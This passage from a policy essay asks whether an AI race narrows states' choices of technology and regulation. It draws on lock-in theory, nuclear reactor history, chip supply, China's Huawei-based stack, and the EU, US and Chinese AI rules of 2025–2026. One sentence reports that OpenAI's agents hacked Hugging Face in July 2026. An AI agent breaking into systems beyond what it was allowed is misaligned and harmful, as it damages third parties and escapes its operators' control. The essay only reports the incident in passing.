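The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if a state can keep a second design viable while it rushes ahead with the first, racing costs it money but leaves it free to choose between them.

### Why sensible adopters can pick the worse design

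The best-known account of how adoption changes costs is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It considers technologies that improve as more people use them, because engineers learn from each installation and suppliers of parts and training appear. In Arthur's simplest example, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. The table gives the payoff to the next adopter of each design.

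| Earlier adopters of the same design | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| **Payoff from B** | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so picks A. That makes A slightly better for the second adopter, while B still offers 4 because nobody has used it. Everyone after that picks A for the same reason. Although each adopter makes the best choice available at the time, the one who follows the first hundred gets 20, but would have got 34 if those hundred had chosen B.

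The table also shows why delay makes correction more expensive. Suppose that payoffs rise in a straight line between the columns, and that a government pays people to choose B until B can compete unaided. If it starts before anyone has adopted A, it must pay 20 adopters a total of 63. If it starts after 100 people have adopted A, it must pay 54 adopters a total of about 435. Starting late costs about seven times as much, so a state that could have afforded the policy at first may no longer be able to.

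*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) sets out an early version of the model, in which adopters have different tastes. Half prefer design A and half prefer design B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose that someone who prefers B values it over A by a margin *m*, and that each earlier adopter of a design adds *r* to its payoff. That person will choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds *m*/*r*. If *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, a lead of more than ten is enough. Sooner or later chance produces such a lead for one design, and everybody chooses it from then on.

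In Arthur's model, adopters have to replace their old machine on the date it wears out, so they buy whatever is best that day and cannot wait for something better. This assumption is rather artificial for most purchases, but it is realistic for a government that believes a rival will overtake it next year.

### How often lock-in does harm

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), doubt that this happens much outside economists' models. They point out that many choices last without being bad, and that others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. To show that a market failed, one has to find a case where people could have known that another design was better, and where switching to it would have been worth the expense. They found no convincing case.

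Their main example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its rival VHS used a bigger cassette and could record for longer, which buyers wanted. VHS outsold Betamax in the United States within months of its launch there, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax lost despite its early lead, and tests found no consistent advantage in its picture quality.

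Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that somebody would step in to prevent the outcome in Arthur's table. If a company owned B, it could pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones. A hundred adopters would get 1,450 between them from A and 1,750 from B, so B's owner could afford to outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently because they added up eleven groups of ten. Their argument survives the correction.)

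This is a strong objection to the idea that markets routinely settle on bad technology. It is weaker against the argument about racing, because B's owner needs investors who will accept losses for years, and a race favours whatever works now. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) also limits its finding to private markets and says that less is known about other settings, so the finding does not cover a defence ministry choosing a weapon.

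Autonomy is also different from efficiency. A state can adopt the best design in the world and still lose autonomy if only one foreign company makes it. By contrast, households that bought VHS in 1984 had settled on one format but could choose among many manufacturers. The argument about racing therefore depends on whether the leading AI design has become too difficult to leave and whether the state has good reason to want to be able to leave, not on whether the design is bad.

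### Competition as selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a different reason why competition might narrow the range of technologies. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), he argues that military and economic competition can take away societies' choice of technology. Societies try different technologies and different ways of organising work and war around them. Those that gain wealth and power as a result expand, and their neighbours copy them or lose ground. Eventually, most surviving societies use the technologies and methods that brought wealth and power, whether or not anyone wanted them.

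Dafoe argues that this describes large groups of societies over long periods better than it describes one society over a few years, when politics and accident have more influence. It also holds only if competition is severe enough to hurt those who choose differently and one technology is much more useful in that competition than the others. Tokugawa Japan is a common example. Facing little threat from abroad, it let its gunmaking stagnate for two centuries, then rearmed hurriedly after American warships arrived in 1853.

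In Arthur's model, an inferior design survives because it was adopted early, whereas in Dafoe's account it should eventually lose. However, "inferior" in Dafoe's account means less useful for getting rich or winning wars. A society might prefer AI that inspectors can understand or that uses little electricity, but competition would favor such designs only if they also brought wealth or military power.

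For AI, the conditions seem to hold for only some choices. The wars of 2026 suggest that a threatened state can hardly do without military AI. But if Späth is right that most states don't need a frontier model, several designs may be good enough, and a state then loses no competitive ground by picking the second best. Dafoe's argument is therefore a good reason to expect nearly all states to use AI, but not to expect them all to use the same chips and models.

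### How light-water reactors won

Nuclear power is the clearest case of a military race influencing the choice of a civilian design. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. This makes it compact, but ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs enriched uranium. Reactors moderated by graphite or by heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium but tend to be larger.

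Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine and chose a pressurised-water design. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The American government also gave Rickover the job of building a civilian power station, and his team adapted a design for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Britain had connected a gas-cooled graphite reactor to its grid in 1956, and the Soviet Union a small reactor in 1954.

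*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses this history to test the theory developed by Arthur and others. Cowan starts from the view that light water is inferior to other reactor types, and attributes its dominance largely to the navy's early adoption and heavy development of it. By the time utilities were ready to buy, light water had years of engineering experience behind it that no other American design could match.

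Government money added to the light-water reactor's lead. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the stated aims of federal policy were cheap energy for industry and American competitiveness in atomic technology. The Atomic Energy Commission received about 20% of federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s, and around 40% of its research budget went to power reactors. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of the better design to subsidise its first customers, but here the owners of the leading design used the same tactic, and it worked just as well for them.

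It is still hard to say whether the world got the worse reactor, because nobody built the other types in comparable numbers to find out how cheap they would have become. Britain stayed with gas-cooled graphite reactors and had serious trouble with some of them. Dungeness B, which it began building in the mid-1960s, first supplied electricity in 1983. Britain then ordered an American-designed light-water reactor for Sizewell.

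The premise that the alternatives disappear is also only partly true. Canada developed a heavy-water reactor that runs on natural uranium, used the design in all its nuclear power stations, and exported it to countries including South Korea and Romania. Canada was not racing to build a nuclear submarine. It had wartime heavy-water expertise it could use and no enrichment plant, and its government funded the design for decades.

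### Whether France lost autonomy by switching

France had better political reasons than most countries to avoid the American light-water design. Its atomic energy commission and its state utility, EDF, had been building gas-cooled graphite reactors since the 1950s. These ran on natural uranium, which France could mine. Light-water reactors needed enriched uranium, and the United States controlled almost all of the supply for sale in the West. The graphite reactors could also make plutonium for French bombs. Charles de Gaulle favoured them, but EDF's managers came to believe that light-water plants would produce cheaper electricity. In November 1969, seven months after de Gaulle resigned, the government gave up the French design. Framatome, a French company, then built pressurised-water reactors under a Westinghouse licence.

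France lost technical autonomy as soon as it switched, because it gave up a design its own engineers controlled for one that needed an American company's permission and, at first, American fuel. Its later decisions reduced this dependence. In 1971 it bought enrichment services from the Soviet Union, which gave it a second supplier, and in 1979 it opened an enrichment plant at Tricastin, built with several partner countries. After the oil shock of 1973, the government ordered reactors in large batches, so Framatome learned by building the same design repeatedly. In 1981 a cooperation agreement between equals replaced the licence, and by about 1990 nuclear power supplied three-quarters of French electricity.

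By then France depended far less on foreign oil than it had in 1969, and it could build, fuel and export the reactors itself. It had probably gained autonomy overall, but it had also put almost all of its nuclear capacity into one type of reactor, so a single fault could affect much of the country's supply. In 2022, after inspectors found corrosion in the pipes of several reactors, EDF shut down many reactors for checks and repairs, and nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years.

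France could recover because Westinghouse sold it the knowledge as well as the machines, and because it had the money and engineers to use that knowledge. These conditions are less common in AI. Nvidia sells finished chips, so a state that buys a hundred thousand of them learns how to run a data centre but little about how to make the next chip. Open-weight models are closer to the Westinghouse licence, since a state's engineers can study them and build on them.

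### Chips, software and the cost of leaving

In AI, the strongest candidate for lock-in is the combination of Nvidia's chips and CUDA, the software Nvidia released in 2007 for programming them. Researchers wrote their tools for CUDA because they had Nvidia chips, and later buyers chose Nvidia because the tools already worked. Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that competition between incompatible networks starts out unstable but tends to end in a monopoly that new entrants struggle to challenge. They also conclude that dominant firms probably choose incompatibility too often, because it protects their profits.

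The race has, however, made the market for AI chips so large that Google and Amazon have found it worthwhile to design their own. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, which shows that a rich and capable company can avoid dependence on one chip designer even while it is racing. But Google and Amazon are American too, so their chips don't protect a foreign state from US government decisions.

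For most users the difficulty of leaving builds up slowly. Chatham House warns that it can happen "through stealth", as proprietary programming interfaces, data formats and specialised staff accumulate. It does not put a figure on the cost, and published measurements are scarce. Most of what exists describes how often customers switch or how particular attempts went:

- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year.
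- The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, surveyed companies that use language models in 2025. About 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one.
- The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on hand. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.
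- Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that they could train a large model on lower-grade chips for about 20% less than on top-end ones.

The first two figures could reflect high switching costs, but customers may also stay because they are satisfied. The figures do suggest that models are easier to change than clouds, which is expected because a company can often replace one model with another by rewriting a modest amount of software. The two Chinese cases support different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. DeepSeek lost months in its attempt, and such delays matter most to a company at the frontier. Ant's figure covers the price of a training run but not the engineering that made the run possible. None of these figures measures the cost to a whole state, which would also have to retrain officials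 and move its records.

Policy can make it easier for a government to leave a supplier it chose in a hurry. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, obliges cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and bans charges for doing so from January 2027. A government worried about lock-in can gain more from rules like these than from a slower race.

Public supercomputers can reduce a state's dependence on rented cloud computing, but usually not its dependence on foreign chips. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. They trained it on a public machine and released both the training data and the weights, so Switzerland has a model that it can inspect completely. However, the machine runs on Nvidia chips, as does JUPITER, the European supercomputer in Germany, which has about 24,000 of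 them. Finland's LUMI uses chips from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, and a research group that learns to use LUMI gains skills that make a second supplier more practical. Public buyers can preserve an alternative to Nvidia this way, but they have to accept some inconvenience now to have a choice later, which is difficult for a government that thinks it is behind.

### Large models and the designs they displaced

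Chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery," the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the best idea. Neural network researchers waited decades for suitable chips, until graphics processors developed for video games turned out to do the necessary arithmetic quickly. The transformer suits these processors very well. Researchers whose design needs a different kind of chip have to wait for someone to build it, and chipmakers have little reason to do so before the design has users.

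There is some evidence that AI research has become narrower. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies covered a less diverse range of topics than those from universities, and were more influential. This was before the present race between the United States and China intensified, so the race can't be the original cause. Commercial competition and the success of deep learning explain the pattern well enough.

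*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that small models could do much of the routine work for which companies now use large ones, and do it more cheaply. Among the reasons companies have been slow to change, it lists the money they have already put into central infrastructure for large models. It cites an estimate that this investment reached $57 billion in 2024, about ten times the market for the services the infrastructure was meant to supply. The paper argues a position and does not measure how much research on small models has been forgone. Still, its account fairly closely matches the mechanism in Arthur's model, and it comes from researchers at the company that gains most from large data centres.

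Evidence that racing has crowded out promising designs is suggestive at best. Proving it would require identifying a design that researchers abandoned for lack of time or chips, and showing that it would have become competitive with more of both. Meanwhile, developers under heavy competitive pressure have kept changing the transformer. In late 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot both released models that replaced most of the standard attention layers, which compare every word with every earlier one, with layers that need less computation. Nvidia has published hybrid models too. These are variations on a successful design, not the completely different one a state might have hoped for, but they do make AI cheaper to run on modest hardware.

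### China's alternative stack

China, one of the two main racers, is the most serious counterexample to the argument. Because of the rivalry, the world had more designs to choose from by 2026 than it would otherwise have had.

Before the American export controls, Chinese companies mostly bought their AI chips from Nvidia, as one would expect from the argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that his company had once held 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips. The controls made the supply of Nvidia's chips unreliable, and developers began to design around whatever they could get. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had made this chip to comply with the rules then in force by cutting the speed at which the chips exchange data by more than half.

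The restriction influenced the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them divided among "experts", separate parts of the network that may sit on different machines. It uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines to reduce the data crossing the slow connections. They estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

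Huawei's individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them with optical links. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that this system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but used about four times the electricity. That design would make little sense in most countries, but China has the electricity for it. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model of 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of the company's own processors, so training at that scale without Nvidia is possible.

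Some of this would have happened anyway. Google researchers were already using mixture-of-experts layers in language models in 2017, and every developer wants lower costs. China also had an industrial policy for chips long before the export controls. But it is hard to explain why DeepSeek's design fits the particular weakness of its chips without the controls. Chinese companies would also hardly have put so much effort into Huawei's software if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

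The case weakens the premise that a state under a deadline adopts whichever design is already ahead. That premise assumes that the state can get the leading design and expects to keep getting it. When a rival supplies that design, neither is certain, and a government may accept a slower start to avoid depending on its opponent. The case does not weaken the premise that adoption makes a design cheaper. Beijing is relying on that effect. In late 2025 it told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, which gives Huawei and its competitors the early customers that Arthur's design B never had.

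Racing does not expand everyone's options. The new designs emerged more because China was denied chips than because it was in a hurry. Chinese companies in a hurry still wanted Nvidia's chips, as the scale of the smuggling shows. Beijing's purchasing rule also limits the operators of those data centres, who must use worse chips now so that the country may have better ones later. Domestic supply is still small. China has sustained a second design at great expense, and with a home market that no middle power has.

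Other states have benefited mainly from models, which they can download and keep. Huawei's Ascend chips are much harder to get, because the company has few to spare and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could violate American export rules. States can still combine suppliers to some extent, as Japan does by pairing American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models for government use. Chatham House warns that a mixed system takes considerable expertise and costs more to manage than a single supplier's, and that buying from all sides may make each of them suspicious.

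## How racing narrows the choice of laws and oversight

An AI race can make a state less willing or less able to pass AI laws, even though foreign governments can rarely strike those laws down. A government may drop, weaken or delay a rule because it fears falling behind (regulatory chill). Companies may move somewhere with looser rules, or get what they want by threatening to move (relocation). AI may also change faster than legislators can write laws for it (outpacing).

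Each mechanism needs a different remedy. A government that avoids regulating for fear of falling behind a rival could regulate as soon as it changed its view of that rival. If companies threaten to leave, the government needs rules they can't escape by moving, and if AI outpaces its laws, it needs laws it can revise quickly.

### Relocation and the pull of a large market

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft of the EU's general law on AI. He withdrew the threat within days. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

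Some of these warnings have little to do with safety rules. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas because of problems with the energy supply. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reports that OpenAI threatened to move unless the government gave it more support. Both companies are still in San Francisco, although a California law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026.

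An AI developer also gains less by moving abroad to avoid regulation than a factory does by moving to avoid pollution rules. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai must still comply unless it gives up its EU customers.

Researchers have looked in several other fields for races to the bottom, in which governments keep loosening rules to attract business. In "Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?" (2008), Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano found that rich countries responded to each other's tax cuts. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found that governments also weakened labour rights in response to one another, but more by relaxing enforcement than by changing their laws. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), however, compared 24 countries and found that their environmental policies became more alike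 and stricter between 1970 and 2000. If AI resembles labour rights, a race would weaken enforcement before it led governments to repeal any laws.

A large market's rules can even affect products sold elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford explains that companies often follow EU requirements worldwide because this is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. She expects this when the market is too big to abandon, its regulators are capable and choose strict rules, the rules protect people who can't easily move, such as consumers, and it is hard to make different versions of the product for different regions.

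AI meets these conditions only partly. A developer won't want to train a second frontier model just for Europe, so rules about training and safety tests could spread. But the developer can filter a model's answers differently in each country, or keep a product out of Europe, as several American companies have done. Bradford's mechanism also depends on customers, so it has little effect on military AI or on models that a company uses only internally.

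### Outpacing and Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change a technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalls a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

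A race makes both parts of the dilemma worse. Developers release each system before anyone has learned much from the previous one, and fast adoption entrenches a technology sooner.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

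Exact technical definitions can go out of date especially fast. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A common estimate of the operations used to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters it uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. A law with this threshold would not have covered the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, even though that model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and alarmed Washington more than any other in early 2025.

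Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Legislators can follow his advice by letting a regulator update a law's thresholds, as the AI Act does. Blocking new laws makes decisions harder to correct. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" about a federal proposal to block state AI laws for that long.

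### Whether giving up regulation buys security

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state should put off oversight until it has won the race. He argues that this makes sense only if three premises are true:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Oversight slows developers down enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more to a state's security than hasty development takes away.

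Abiri rejects all three. To argue that a lead won't last, he cites a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But most estimates from 2026 still gave the United States a lead of four to eight months. His figures on cost are more persuasive. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

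He concludes that states are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. However, fast copying also weakens the case for a state regulating alone. If a rival can reproduce a dangerous ability within months and publish it in an open-weight model, a state that restrains its own developers will soon face that ability anyway.

Abiri's evidence that oversight causes little delay comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, financial companies that tested new products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding. American regulators' median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after reforms that began in 1992, but a 9.9-month review would still use up the whole American lead in AI. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early data on AI regulation, but the questions were about digital assets. He reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to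 hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. He uses this to show that China regulates AI, but it also shows that oversight can cause long delays.

Some rules delay companies more than others. A company can publish a safety plan or report an accident without delaying a release, but it could lose months if it had to wait for a licence before training a model.

Abiri's argument about security is stronger. He expects unregulated AI to bring more cyberattacks and misinformation soon, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Because others can steal or copy a model, a state that drops its safeguards also gives its enemies better tools. When every state does this, all of them become less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation". In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models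 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). America's lead over China did not protect against this. A lead could still be worth having if a rival's AI would do greater damage, so the third premise depends on how one weighs two uncertain dangers.

Abiri therefore makes a better case that a racing state can afford light rules than that it can afford strict ones.

### Europe's postponement

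Governments often cite competition when they loosen a rule, but that may not be their actual reason. The explanation is more plausible if they had no other sufficient reason and their other actions fit the fear they expressed.

At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Friedrich Merz and Emmanuel Macron promised to help Europe catch up in the AI race and to ease its digital rules, according to Gulf Today's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for digital ‘sovereignty’* (2025). France joined Germany in asking for a one-year pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that Sweden and Czechia also wanted a delay, while Spain and the Netherlands thought a delay would weaken safeguards before they began to work. The Commission proposed a delay the day after the summit.

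The legislators gave a different reason when they adopted the change on 8 July 2026. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they wrote that delays with technical standards and national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the change |
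|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | none | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason is plausible, because a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. The choice of which rules to delay also suggests that the frontier race was not the main cause. A government afraid of losing that race would presumably have relaxed the rules for developers of general-purpose models first, but those rules kept their dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to when the standards were ready. The legislators chose fixed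 dates instead, so late standards cannot extend the delay automatically.

Late standards do not explain the whole package, though, because the legislators also softened a duty that already applied, which required companies to make sure their staff understand AI. They cited the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. Worry about economic competition probably made the package easier to pass, but some delay was likely even without it.

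Meanwhile, the Commission gained enforcement powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

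Europe is still trying to regulate frontier AI, but enforcement may be weak. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges EU leaders to support evaluations and fines as well as questions to companies, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about themselves.

### Washington and the American states

American officials cite the race far more openly. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters said the country needed the moratorium to avoid losing to China.

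The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's later attempts to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws.

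None of these measures is a statute, but states have had to take them into account. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled. The federal government narrowed Colorado's choice of laws through legal pressure, and that pressure has little to do with how fast China develops AI.

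Many of these officials may sincerely worry about rivalry with China, but that is a doubtful explanation for the policy as a whole. The industry had other reasons to oppose regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, opponents had already used the race as an argument against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. A trade group now argues that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, an estimate based on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

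Despite fear of losing to China, the administration had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Almost every senator who had warned about China, including Cruz, voted to drop the moratorium.

US states provide the best evidence that a country in the AI race can still regulate AI. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before training and be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and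 protect employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban and focuses on disclosure and incident reports. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. These laws show that a country in the race can still regulate AI, but in California and New York the rules that could have stopped a model did not become law.

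Congress may now move in the same direction as the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in June 2026 combined a three-year freeze on state laws with audits of four leading developers every six months. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws remain in force. Her version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

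### China's rules on AI services

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, although American opponents of regulation often describe Chinese developers as unregulated. Providers must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and keep their services in line with "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

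Rivalry seems to have influenced what the rules leave out. Regulators dropped the 2023 draft's general licensing requirement and its requirement that AI output be accurate, which developers could hardly have met. Abiri cites scholars who think Beijing did this partly to give its companies an advantage. Because Chinese officials do not debate such decisions in public, this is an inference from successive drafts and official speeches. The final rules cover services for the public and exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a frontier model without registering it if it does not offer the model to the Chinese public.

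China therefore regulates strictly what AI may say to its citizens, but is much more lenient about how companies develop it. The delay to Baidu's chatbot suggests that the government will let a leading company lose time for the sake of political control.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In countries without binding limits on AI development, oversight depends partly on companies' own promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

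Rivalry is a much more convincing cause in Anthropic's case than in Brussels or Washington, because the company's policy makes a pause depend on a competitor's position. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that the risks had proved hard to measure and that governments had been slow to act. A pause would also have cost the company revenue, so fear of less careful rivals was not its only motive.

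Anthropic gave up a promise that it found too burdensome to keep alone. Its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are also American, so Congress could have removed much of the pressure by imposing the same duty on all three, leaving only competition from abroad. The government did not use this freedom to regulate, but the United States has lost less of it than Anthropic's decision might suggest.

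### The rules most exposed to rivalry

Rivalry most affects rules that slow a country's own developers but not foreign ones. Limits on development do this, and they have fared badly in California, New York and China, and in Anthropic's policy. A content rule applies to everyone who sells in the country, including foreign companies, so it disadvantages domestic developers less.

Limits on military use are vulnerable for the same reason, since no government can impose its limits on a rival's army. OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Google ended its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in a "global competition". When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The EU's AI Act also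 exempts military systems, but this is weaker evidence of pressure from the race because the EU treaties already leave national security to member states.

Content rules have become stricter even during the race. The EU's ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the EU delayed its consumer rules on AI in hiring and lending, and Colorado weakened its own.

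This pattern may have causes other than competition. Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims and few defenders, whereas the harm from a badly controlled frontier model is uncertain and may be years away. Even if no country were racing, legislators would probably find it easier to ban sexual deepfakes than to regulate frontier models.

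## Whether falling behind costs more autonomy than racing

One argument for racing is that it may leave a state with more autonomy than not racing would, even if the state ends up with fewer designs to choose from and weaker laws. If other countries own the best AI, they decide who gets it and on what terms, and a state that needs it may have to make concessions on many other issues.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives the strongest form of the argument that a state loses more autonomy by falling behind than by racing. If frontier systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can rely on the United States to share them, then a country without its own system is at the mercy of those that have one. Every country would therefore need its own, "however high the costs". Leicht would rather see allies make themselves useful to American AI companies and negotiate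 for access, but he thinks the evidence increasingly points to the worst case.

He says that nobody contests the logic, only the premises. But a country that needs a frontier system may still be unable to build one. With that step filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. The best AI gives its owners a decisive advantage over states with second-best AI.
2. The governments that control the best AI can withhold it.
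3. They are likely enough to do so that other states can't rely on them.
4. A state that races can reach the frontier and stay there.
5. Racing costs that state less autonomy than dependence would.

### Cutting off and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) how one government can withhold what another needs. Many international networks run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, a government needs suitable laws and capable agencies, not just a hub on its territory.

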